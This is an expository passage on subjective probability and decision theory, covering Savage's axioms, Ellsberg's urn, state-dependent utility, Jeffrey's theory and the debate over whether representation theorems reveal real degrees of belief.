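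P6 solves both problems by providing finer events for comparison. Suppose the agent will also see the result of ten coin tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent is indifferent between $100 on any one sequence and $100 on any other, it considers them all equally likely, so each must have probability 1/1,024. The argument assumes only this indifference, so the coin need not be fair.

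The agent now chooses between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if the tosses give one of *k* listed sequences. It prefers the rain bet when *k* is 0 and the coin bet when *k* is 1,024, so its preference must change somewhere in between. Ten questions are enough to find where, because each one can halve the remaining range. For instance, if the agent prefers the rain bet at 512 but not at 768, its probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next question uses 640.

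Suppose the agent turns out to prefer the rain bet when *k* is 614 but not when *k* is 615. Then

614/1,024 < P(rain) ≤ 615/1,024

so its probability of rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Twenty tosses give 1,048,576 sequences, which would narrow the range to less than a millionth. As the number of tosses grows, only one number remains inside all of the ranges, so only one probability of rain fits the agent's preferences.

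Savage showed that, given the other axioms, P6 guarantees events that can replace the coin-toss sequences, so his proof doesn't depend on coins. The probabilities also add up correctly. If rain is exactly as likely as getting one of 614 sequences, snow is exactly as likely as getting one of 102 others, and it can't both rain and snow, then P2 implies that "rain or snow" is as likely as getting one of the 716.

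### From probabilities to utilities

Once every event has a probability, each act with finitely many outcomes assigns a probability to each of its outcomes. Savage proved that an agent that satisfies the axioms is indifferent between any two such acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so these acts can be treated as lotteries. The proof uses P2 to derive the independence axiom for lotteries and P6 to derive continuity, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for finding utilities applies.

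In the umbrella example, we can set the walker's utility for "wet" at 0 and for "dry and unencumbered" at 10. To find the utility of "dry but encumbered", we compare that outcome with a bet that gives "dry and unencumbered" if one of *k* listed sequences comes up and "wet" otherwise. If the walker is indifferent between the two when *k* is 512, "dry but encumbered" has utility 5.

We can now predict a choice that we haven't asked the walker about. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − P(rain)), which is between 3.994 and 4.004, and taking it has an expected utility of 5. If the walker satisfies the axioms, they must prefer to take it.

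### What the theorem establishes

Pawitan and Lee and Molnar both set out the result for all seven axioms. An agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability function P and a utility function *u* such that, for any two acts,

*f* ≽ *g* if and only if EU(*f*) ≥ EU(*g*)

where P and *u* have these properties:

- P is finitely additive, meaning that the addition law holds for any finite number of events.
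- P is endlessly divisible. For any event A and any fraction *r* between 0 and 1, some part of A has probability *r* × P(A).
- *u* is bounded, so there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, and it does not give every outcome the same value.

Only one P fits the agent's preferences. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utilities are unique except for scale and zero point, so any other utility function that works equals *a* × *u* + *b* for some positive *a* and some *b*. If every act has finitely many outcomes, P1 to P6 are enough. Because P is endlessly divisible, each single state has probability 0, so we calculate expected utility by summing over outcomes (or with an integral) instead of over states.

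P is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If utilities can vary with the state, many other probability functions fit the same preferences.

Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility with a P and *u* of this kind satisfies all seven axioms. But someone who considers only the three horses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, may rank every bet by its expected utility and still violate P6, because there are no events smaller than a single horse winning. So an agent that violates P1 or P2 can't be represented as maximising expected utility with any probability and utility functions, but one that violates P6 may be.

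P need not obey the stronger addition law for infinitely many events, which standard probability theory requires. An agent can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms and give a hypothesis probability 1/2, even though it gives that hypothesis probability 1 conditional on each of infinitely many possible observations, one of which is certain to be made. Pawitan and Lee note that adding a continuity condition, as Villegas did in 1964, restores the stronger law.

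Savage also obtained conditional probabilities from preferences given an event E, meaning what the agent prefers now on the supposition that E happens. The axioms concern a single ranking at a single time, so they don't require the agent to conditionalize when it later learns E.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make but that no probability function fits. Someone will draw one ball from an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

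| | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. If they are maximising expected utility and prefer $100 to nothing, their preference for I means that

P(red) > P(black)

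and their preference for IV means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first preference. Changing the utility of money doesn't remove the contradiction, which depends only on $100 being better than nothing. The choices violate P2 in the same way as the horse race example would, with yellow in place of horse C.

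Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, because people seem to avoid bets whose chances they don't know. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part I* describes a different rule that does fit these choices. An agent that is unsure which of several probability functions is right ranks each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. If the agent considers every mixture of black and yellow possible, its lowest chances of winning bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so it prefers I to II and IV to III. The agent has definite opinions about the urn, but we need a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, to describe them.

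The main reason for calling the pattern irrational is the sure-thing principle. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets, so it's hard to see why it should affect the choice between red and black. Pawitan and Lee also construct a Dutch book. Suppose an agent prices bets I and IV at about $33 and $67, but prices the ambiguous bets II and III at only $30 and $65. A bookmaker buys II and III from the agent for $95 in total. Exactly one of them will pay, whichever ball is drawn, so the agent pays out $100 and loses $5.

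This Dutch book depends on the package principle, which was one of the weaker premises in the last section. Bets II and III are ambiguous individually, but together they pay exactly $100. An agent that dislikes unknown chances has no reason to value the pair at less than $100, and could refuse to sell it for $95. The argument also assumes that the agent would sell an ambiguous bet for the same price it would pay to buy it. Someone who doesn't know the chances might offer only $30 for bet II but want much more to sell it.

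The argument from the sure-thing principle has a similar answer. Adding yellow to a bet on black replaces an unknown chance with a known one, while adding it to a bet on red does the opposite. If it is reasonable to care whether you know the chances, yellow is relevant to the choice.

Pawitan and Lee suggest that people may be imagining two separate draws, in which case there is indeed no sure loss. But people's choices still wouldn't fit a probability function in any natural way, because they would have to think black was less likely than red on one draw and more likely on the other, from the same urn.

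Ellsberg tried the choices on well-known economists and statisticians. Some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others violated them, and some still wanted to after thinking it over. Savage, among others, found to his dismay that he wanted to violate the sure-thing principle. When Allais caught him in a violation some years earlier, he had changed one of his preferences and written that he had "corrected an error".

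The sure loss doesn't show that the pattern is irrational, since an ambiguity-averse agent can avoid the loss by evaluating its bets together. The case against such an agent therefore depends on whether P2 is plausible in its own right, which is much less clear for this urn than for the horse race. If the pattern is rational, an agent can be rational even though no single probability function represents its preferences.

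### What the agent has to rank

A defender of P2 could say that we have described Ellsberg's outcomes too coarsely. Perhaps "winning nothing" is worse after turning down a bet with known chances, and so should count as a separate outcome. We answered the objection to P3 the same way, by replacing "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather". But more detailed outcomes create a problem elsewhere in the theory.

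Savage's theorem assumes that the agent ranks every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could perform it. John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold. The more detail we add to the outcomes to make P2 and P3 plausible, the more of these nonsensical acts there are.

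Constant acts are among the worst cases. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who chooses a plane over a train and then finds the flight cancelled. Arriving by air at a certain time was one possible outcome of choosing the plane, and the corresponding constant act would produce it even if the flight was cancelled. Savage's own standard example is about whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. Here a constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg was rotten. Gaifman and Liu had earlier called this ability to move outcomes between states "miraculous" in *Context-dependent Utilities*.

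The worked example above had the same problem. To measure the walker's utilities, we used a bet that made the walker wet or dry depending on coin tosses, whatever the weather. The number of acts is also enormous. Two kinds of weather and ten tosses give 2,048 states, so with only three outcomes there are 3²⁰⁴⁸ acts, a number with 978 digits.

Many practical decisions don't come close to this. *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception* (Pivato and Vergopoulos, 2018) describes a doctor choosing between drugs whose effects vary smoothly with a patient's blood chemistry. No drug could cure everyone below some exact cholesterol level and harm everyone above it, but Savage's theorem would require the doctor to rank such a drug against the real ones. The doctor would also need preferences conditional on events that no instrument can detect.

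How much this matters depends partly on what preferences are. If they are judgements, an agent might be able to compare impossible acts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites an argument by James Dreier that the problem is not so important. If preferences are dispositions to choose, it's unclear what would make it true that someone would choose one impossible act over another. Molnar replies that we can always add hypothetical acts to an agent's ranking without changing its preferences among the original ones. But there are often several ways to add them, and different ways may lead to different probability functions. The theorem would then give a unique probability function for each enlarged ranking, without showing that the original preferences determine a unique one.

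Savage also needed states that don't depend on the agent's choice. Suppose a smoker divides the states into "I live to 80" and "I die before 80". If smoking is more enjoyable in both states, smoking looks like the better act, even though it makes an early death more likely. Savage would have to use different states, such as how the smoker's body would react to cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that to choose suitable states, we must already know what the agent believes its acts affect. But the theorem was supposed to derive the agent's beliefs from its preferences.

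Gaifman and Liu relax some of these demands. They prove a version of the theorem that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, instead of one for every outcome. It covers acts with finitely many outcomes, and gives utilities only to outcomes that some available act could produce. They argue that human decisions need nothing more. Their version still requires endlessly divisible states and an agent who ranks every act that we can make by combining parts of other acts.

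### Two alternatives to Savage's framework

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler theorem in 1963. In their theorem, the outcomes of acts are lotteries with known chances, so the agent can compare "$100 if it rains" directly with a 60% chance of $100. If it is indifferent, its probability of rain is 0.6. The known chances replace the coin tosses, so the theorem works with as few as two states and without P6. But some probabilities are in the theory from the start, and the agent has to accept them.

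Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker removed the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. Their agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts, by how much it would like them to be true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) × P(*pᵢ* | *p*)

The desirability of smoking therefore depends on the probability of an early death given that the agent smokes, so the agent can describe its decision in the natural way. The agent also doesn't have to rank anything it considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the framework for these reasons and because Savage's agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts.

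The most distinctive axiom of Jeffrey's theory is averaging, which requires "*p* or *q*" to rank between *p* and *q* when they can't both be true. For example, visiting one of two museums without knowing which can't rank above visiting the one you prefer. Another axiom, impartiality, plays a similar role to P4 but is harder to motivate. Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it".

| | Savage | Anscombe–Aumann | Bolker–Jeffrey |
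|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Every function from states to outcomes | Every function from states to lotteries | Propositions it considers possible |
| Probabilities assumed at the start | None | The chances in the lotteries | None |
| Endlessly divisible states or propositions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must rank impossible acts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability function | Unique | Unique | Usually not unique |

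Bolker and Jeffrey's theory describes a more realistic agent, but its uniqueness result is much weaker. If there is a limit to how good or how bad things can be, the same preferences can fit several probability functions, and these may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone have mostly ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right to allow several probability functions, and that we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine a person's beliefs. To get a unique probability function, he suggests adding axioms about which propositions the agent considers more likely, instead of trying to derive those comparisons from its preferences.

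## How many probability functions fit the same choices

According to Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits an agent's preferences if we adopt the conventions that an outcome has the same utility in every state and that the agent combines probabilities and utilities by taking an expectation. If we drop either convention, infinitely many other probability functions fit the same preferences.

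### Letting utility vary with the state

Suppose an agent is betting on two states, and an act pays *x*₁ dollars in the first and *x*₂ dollars in the second. Savage's method gives each state a probability of 1/2 and gives $*x* a utility of *x*, so the agent ranks acts by

0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

Now give the states probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 instead, and let $*x* have a utility of 0.625*x* in the first state and 2.5*x* in the second. The expected utility of an act is then

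0.8 × 0.625*x*₁ + 0.2 × 2.5*x*₂ = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

Both descriptions rank every act the same way, so no choice between acts can show which one is right.

Sometimes the second description is the natural one. For example, a man might think his wife has only a 1/5 chance of surviving an operation, and money would be worth four times as much to him if she lived. He will pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on her survival and the same for a $1 bet on her death. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he gives her an even chance of surviving. His prices are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. Aumann described a similar husband in a 1971 letter to Savage.

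The same trick works for any number of states. Take the probability function *p* and utility function *u* from Savage's theorem, and choose any other probability function *q* that is positive wherever *p* is. Then define a new utility for each outcome *x* in each state *s*:

*v*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

In every state, *q*(*s*) × *v*(*x*, *s*) equals *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*), so every act has the same expected utility under both pairs. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that we could even give all of Savage's agents the same probabilities, such as an equal probability for every state, and attribute all differences in their behaviour to their utilities.

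Strictly, this formula needs a finite number of states, while in Savage's theorem each single state has probability 0. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) gives a version that covers Savage's case. It multiplies the probabilities by a positive function of the state, rescales them to add up to 1, and divides the utilities by the same function. In the example above, the function is 1.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second.

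Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem can arise just from a choice of currency. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a version with two states. A euro will be worth $1 in the first state and $2 in the second, and a trader is indifferent between $100 in the first state and $100 in the second. Applying Savage's method to the trader's bets in dollars gives each state a probability of 1/2. But €100 in the second state is worth $200, so the trader is indifferent between that and €200 in the first state. Applying the method to bets in euros therefore gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The same trader's preferences satisfy the axioms in both currencies, and the probabilities depend on which currency we assume has the same value in every state.

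### What P3 and P4 leave open

P3 and P4, which are meant to make utility independent of the state, rule out only some kinds of dependence. P3 concerns only the order of outcomes in each state, which doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities in that state by a positive number. The husband satisfies P4 too. A prize of either $100 or $200 is worth four times as much to him if his wife lives, so the size of the prize doesn't affect how he ranks the bets.

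The axioms do exclude more drastic kinds of state-dependence. P3 rules out changes between states in how outcomes are ranked, and P4 rules out some changes in the utility gaps between them. Suppose two states are equally likely, and $*x* has a utility of *x* in the first and 12√*x* in the second. With a $100 prize, the agent would rather bet on the second state (120 against 100), but with a $400 prize it would rather bet on the first (400 against 240), so it violates P4. Wakker and Zank (1999) show in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* that dropping P4 from Savage's axioms allows utilities to vary in this way.

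A stricter axiom couldn't single out one probability function, because the axioms constrain only the agent's ranking of acts, and both descriptions give the same ranking. To get a unique probability function, Savage has to assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni objects that this convention "lacks choice-theoretic meaning".

More detailed outcomes, such as "$100 with my wife alive", don't remove the need for this assumption. The husband would have to rank an act that gives him this outcome even if she dies, and we could still rescale its utility from state to state. Ramsey's method needs the same assumption. As Baccelli notes, indifference between betting on a proposition and betting against it shows a credence of 1/2 only if the prizes are worth the same whether the proposition is true or false.

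The agent's choices reveal much more about its desires than about its beliefs. All these rescaled descriptions agree on the order of the outcomes, and on which gaps between outcomes are larger, within each non-null state. Baccelli observes that for most decision theorists, measuring utility involves nothing more than this. But the only thing the descriptions agree on about probability is that every non-null state has a probability above zero. A null state can have any probability below 1, because an agent that considers the state likely but is indifferent to everything that could happen in it chooses just like an agent that considers it impossible.

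### Choices that might separate belief from desire

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze suggested studying choices that affect which state obtains. Suppose the agent in the first example will have $100 in either state, and can pay to move 0.1 of the probability from the first state to the second. If money is worth the same in both states, the shift is worthless to the agent. On the other description, $100 has utility 62.5 in the first state and 250 in the second, so the shift raises expected utility from 100 to 0.7 × 62.5 + 0.3 × 250 = 118.75, and the agent should be willing to pay something for it. Savage's theory excludes this choice because his agents can't influence the states. In Karni's alternative theory they can, and their choices determine a unique set of probabilities.

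It matters which description is right in insurance, for example. An insurer might describe a customer's current preferences perfectly but be wrong about the customer's probabilities and utilities. Karni warns that when new information requires a new policy, the insurer may then offer one that the customer will buy but that doesn't give them the intended incentive to take care.

Drèze's solution works less well if influencing the state takes effort, because the benefit in probability and the cost in utility can cancel out. In an example of Baccelli's, an agent with a utility of *x* for $*x* gives three states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. An act that pays $49, $25 or $1 in those states is worth exactly $25 to it. The act is also worth $25 to an agent that has a utility of √*x* and probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, since

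7 × 12/35 + 5 × 17/35 + 1 × 6/35 = 5 = √25

The second agent could work harder to get the $49 but enjoy its winnings less. We can do the same for every other act, with a different pair of functions each time. So an agent whose probabilities and utilities both change from act to act can have the same preferences as one with fixed probabilities and utilities.

Another approach is to ask about lotteries in which the state is part of the prize, such as an even chance of "my wife lives and I have $100". According to *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), an agent's preferences over such lotteries and over ordinary acts together determine a unique probability function for the states in which the agent cares which prize it gets. But nobody can offer the husband that lottery, so we would have to rely on what he says he would prefer. The probabilities may also differ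 from those in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, even for an agent whose preferences look state-independent. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds this for an earlier version of the method.

The problem is less severe for some agents that violate Savage's axioms. One such agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility under several probability functions, which was one explanation of the choices in Ellsberg's example. If its probabilities for the first of two states range from 0.4 to 0.6, it uses 0.4 for acts that turn out better in the first state and 0.6 for acts that turn out better in the second. The rate at which it will trade money between the two states therefore jumps at exactly those acts whose outcomes are equally good in both. By finding the jump, an observer can learn which outcomes have equal utility.

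Baccelli proves a more general result of this kind. If the utility of an outcome in a state doesn't also depend on the act, choices can sometimes identify the probabilities of an agent that violates P2, but never those of an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms. However, Baccelli adds that the agent's set of probabilities may reflect its dislike of unknown chances as well as its beliefs.

### Changing the rule

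We can also keep each outcome's utility the same in every state and change how the agent combines utilities with beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, does this with two characters called Leonard and Maurice, who have the same preferences. Leonard has coherent credences, *p*, and maximises expected utility. Maurice's degrees of belief, *b*, run from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one:

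*b*(A) = 9 × *p*(A) + 1

Before they roll a fair die, Leonard has a credence of 1/6 in each face, and Maurice has a degree of belief of 9 × 1/6 + 1 = 2.5. Maurice's degree of belief in "one or two" is 9 × 1/3 + 1 = 4, which breaks the addition law because 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

Maurice doesn't maximise expected utility. He ranks acts by their "valuation". Suppose an act gives outcome *x*ᵢ if event Eᵢ happens. For each outcome, Maurice multiplies its utility by his degree of belief that he will get it, and then subtracts the utility once. The valuation is the total:

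V(*f*) = Σ [*b*(Eᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ)]

Substituting 9 × *p*(Eᵢ) + 1 for *b*(Eᵢ) gives

V(*f*) = Σ 9 × *p*(Eᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ) = 9 × EU(*f*)

Maurice's valuation of an act is always nine times Leonard's expected utility, so they rank all acts alike. Here are three examples, with a utility of 1 for each dollar:

| Act | Leonard's expected utility | Maurice's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $12 if the die lands six | 1/6 × 12 = 2 | 2.5 × 12 − 12 = 18 |
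| $2 for certain | 1 × 2 = 2 | 10 × 2 − 2 = 18 |
| $3 if the die lands even | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 5.5 × 3 − 3 = 13.5 |

Both men are indifferent between the first two acts and prefer either to the third. Maurice satisfies all of Savage's axioms, even though he doesn't have coherent degrees of belief or maximise expected utility.

Maurice may have the same beliefs as Leonard on a different scale, just as the same length can be given in inches or centimetres. Whether he does depends on what it takes to have a belief, which we can't determine from the men's choices. Some other rules change more than the scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a family of such rules in which the agent's attitude to risk makes up for a change in its beliefs.

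For example, someone might have a degree of belief of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, but weigh bets by the square roots of these numbers, 0.6 and 0.4. This person would make the same bets as someone who maximises expected utility with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. (For acts with more than two outcomes, the rule takes the square root of the degree of belief in doing at least as well as each outcome.) The first person appears doubtful about rain but fond of long shots, while the second is more confident and has no special attitude to risk.

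### Several probability functions in Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory, in which agents rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true, doesn't give a unique probability function even if we keep the expectation rule. Suppose a football fan cares only about the result of a match. The table lists the fan's preferences from best to worst, with two descriptions that fit them.

| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
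|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Win or draw | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Draw | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Draw or defeat | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Defeat | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

On the first description, the fan thinks a win and a defeat are equally likely. On the second, the fan thinks a win is three times as likely as a defeat, but dreads defeat more.

To get the second description, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.5 × Des, where Des is its desirability in the first description, and divide its desirability by the same number. The product of probability and desirability stays the same, so the desirability of "win or draw" is still the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of a win and a draw. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, calls such changes fractional linear transforms.

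Savage would test whether the fan thinks a win is more likely than a defeat by offering the same prize on each. Jeffrey's theory replaces these artificial bets, which his fan doesn't have to rank, with a test based on the impartiality axiom. If two propositions can't both be true and are equally desirable, the test joins each by "or" to a third that is better or worse. The original two are equally likely if the results are still equally desirable. This test can't compare a win with a defeat, because the fan doesn't find them equally desirable.

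The range of possible probabilities depends on how high and how low desirabilities can go. We can replace the 0.5 in the formula with any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of a win could be anything between 0 and 0.8. If the fan also ranks more specific propositions about the match, some with desirabilities close to 10 or −10, the number must be between −0.1 and 0.1 to keep every probability positive. The probability of a win must then be between 0.36 and 0.44. The range shrinks to a single value only if desirability has no upper or lower limit.

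Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes a result which implies that the probability functions that fit an agent's preferences form either a single point or a line segment. It may not be a fault that more than one function can fit. In *probability is real and value is complex*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one argument for Jeffrey's theory is that people's own situations leave some "wiggle room" between probability and preference.

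### Incomplete preferences

We have assumed so far that the agent ranks every option and that we know the whole ranking. But any actual record of choices is finite, whether it lists a person's bets or a language model's answers. It may fit a range of probabilities, as the first few answers about coin tosses did in the last section. More questions would narrow the range only if the agent has further preferences to reveal. If it has none, more than one probability function fits even a complete record of its preferences.

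Suppose an agent considers horse A at least as likely to win a three-horse race as B, B at least as likely as C, and A no more likely to win than to lose, but makes no other comparisons. The probability functions that fit these judgements give A between 1/3 and 1/2, B between 1/4 and 1/2, and C between 0 and 1/3. If the agent values money linearly, a bet that pays $100 if B wins is therefore worth between $25 and $50. This range lies entirely above $20, so we can predict that the agent will choose the bet over a certain $20. We can't predict whether the agent will choose it over a certain $30, because the bet is worth more than $30 under some of the functions and less under others.

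The set of probability functions that represents the agent's preferences isn't unique either. On a graph, these functions form a triangle whose corners give the three horses probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). If one act has at least as much expected utility as another under all three corner functions, it also does under every other function in the triangle. The three corners alone therefore represent the agent's preferences just as well as the whole triangle. Theorists usually choose the largest set that fits, which is another convention.

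### What stays the same

For an agent with a complete ranking, the alternative descriptions differ in how much they change.

| What we change | Which of two events is more likely | Laws of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities vary with the state | Can change | Still hold |
| Probabilities and utilities vary with the act | Can change | Still hold for each act |
| Maurice's rule | Stays the same | Fail |
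| Attitude to risk makes up for changed beliefs | Stays the same | Usually fail |
| A fractional linear transform in Jeffrey's theory | Can change, except between equally desirable propositions | Still hold |

The ranking of options is the same in every row, and so is anything we can define from that ranking alone, such as which events are null and the rate at which the agent will trade money in one state for money in another. If a walker is indifferent between $4 if it rains and $6 if it doesn't, that is true in every row. To conclude that the walker thinks rain is more likely than not, we also have to assume that a dollar is worth as much to them on a dry day as on a wet one.

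## Whether being representable as having beliefs means having them

Even if we accept the conventions that make Savage's probability function unique, conclusions about rational belief require the stronger claim that this function describes what the agent actually believes.

### The argument from representation theorems

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives a version of Zynda's three-premise argument. The first two premises are again that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and that the theorem applies to agents with such preferences. The third, Representation Accuracy, is that the probabilities and utilities the theorem assigns to an agent are its actual degrees of belief and utilities. This premise plays the same role as Zynda's Reality Condition. The conclusion is that ideally rational agents have coherent credences.

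A representation is "accurate" here if it describes the agent's mind correctly, whether or not the agent's beliefs are true. If someone is certain that the Earth is flat, a representation that assigns probability 1 to that belief is accurate.

Allais's and Ellsberg's choices cast doubt on the first premise, and the second is a theorem, given the conventions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, show why the argument also needs the third. In their example, Jones prefers to pour a glass of malt whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he believes and wants. If his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, they satisfy all the axioms, so he can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser even though he isn't one.

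If we conclude only that agents ought to choose *as if* they had coherent credences and maximised expected utility, then, as Meacham and Weisberg point out, we are just telling them to satisfy the axioms, which was the first premise.

### The cash machine and Sherlock Holmes

A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. Meacham and Weisberg use this example to show that a description can fit behaviour and still be false. The example doesn't settle the question for belief, because having a belief, unlike being human, might involve nothing more than being disposed to make certain choices.

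In their other example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer match what he believes and wants.

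Someone might object that a man who still prefers to protect Adler can't have acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection assumes a law connecting beliefs and desires to preferences, and the theorem doesn't imply one. The example therefore shows that Representation Accuracy needs independent support, though it doesn't refute it.

### An empirical claim or a definition?

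Meacham and Weisberg argue that Representation Accuracy has no satisfactory support. They hold that we have no evidence for it if it is an empirical claim, and that the argument's conclusion becomes uninteresting if it is true by definition.

Human beings are poor evidence for the empirical version. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the drive and the saving are the same. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, which Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, describes, most people chose the second of these lotteries:

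| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| Second lottery | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

The first lottery gives at least as good a chance as the second of reaching any amount, and a better chance of reaching $14 or $96, so no expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would choose the second.

We could explain some of these choices by adding to people's utilities, for instance by supposing that shoppers love a bargain. But if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, utility becomes whatever is left of a preference after we take out belief, which is no longer what people ordinarily mean by wanting something.

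None of this refutes Representation Accuracy, which concerns only agents that satisfy the axioms, but it means we have never observed such agents. They might have coherent credences and maximise expected utility, but they might also follow another rule, have beliefs that aren't numerical, or value money differently in different states. Meacham and Weisberg compare Representation Accuracy to the claim that if people were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Perhaps they would have none, or perhaps they would have very strong wills instead.

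According to Christensen, even good evidence of a psychological link between beliefs and preferences would not show that coherence is a standard for belief. Psychologists might discover that only people with paranoid delusions have preferences consistent enough to satisfy the axioms, but that wouldn't make the delusions rational. An argument for that standard needs a deeper connection between beliefs and preferences.

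Being representable as having beliefs would mean having them if an agent's degrees of belief were defined as the probabilities that the theorem assigns. Agents that satisfy the axioms would then automatically have coherent degrees of belief, and agents that violate the axioms would have none, so no agent could have incoherent degrees of belief. Neth notes that the advice to maximise expected utility would also be useless, because everyone with a probability function would already be following it.

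A defender of the definition could answer that decision theory's only advice is to satisfy the axioms. Neth has no decisive objection to this answer but finds it unattractive, because real people almost certainly violate some axiom and would get little help from the theory. The definition might still be worth adopting if it captured what we ordinarily mean by belief.

### Can preferences define belief?

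Ramsey wanted to measure belief, but doubted that we could do it by the intensity of a feeling. He was interested in belief as a "basis of action". In a passage that Christensen quotes, Ramsey adopts the expected-utility rule as a law of psychology. A person's degree of belief in a proposition is then the fraction by which they multiply the goods and bads that depend on it.

Patrick Maher defends a more recent version of this idea, which philosophers call interpretivism. On this view, probabilities and utilities are used to interpret a person's preferences, and the right ones are those that make the best sense of the preferences overall. If someone's preferences fit expected utility perfectly, no further fact about their mind could show the interpretation was wrong. Holmes would therefore still have his old beliefs after the blow.

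Realists deny that being representable as having credences is enough to have them. They hold that credences are real psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Antirealists don't think that talk of credences describes any such underlying states. Meacham and Weisberg argue that antirealists still need evidence for Representation Accuracy, because they too expect research to justify the theoretical terms used in science.

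Christensen's main objection to defining belief by preference is that beliefs explain much besides choices. An athlete may perform badly because of low confidence. Someone may grow more afraid as they become more confident that a stranger is in the house. Patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective medicine, and their preferences between bets do not explain the improvement.

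Someone who hears a stranger in the house will be afraid, more willing to bet that there is an intruder, and more likely to say so. If the belief were just the disposition to bet, we could not explain why that disposition goes together with fear and speech. The natural explanation is that a single state, the degree of belief, causes all three.

It also seems possible to have beliefs without any preferences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but still considers some things more likely than others. He violates Savage's P5, so the theorem assigns him no probabilities. Neth suggests treating P5 as a condition for measuring beliefs rather than for having them. The monk may have credences, but we can't discover them from his choices.

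An interpretivist could respond by interpreting a person's feelings, statements and inferences as well as their preferences. This is more plausible, but it gives up Representation Accuracy. The probabilities that fit someone's preferences perfectly may fit their feelings, statements and inferences badly, and then different probabilities may give the best overall interpretation. If Holmes now expects what Moriarty would expect and fears what Moriarty would fear, his preferences are no longer enough to show that he still has his old beliefs.

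### When two descriptions mean the same thing

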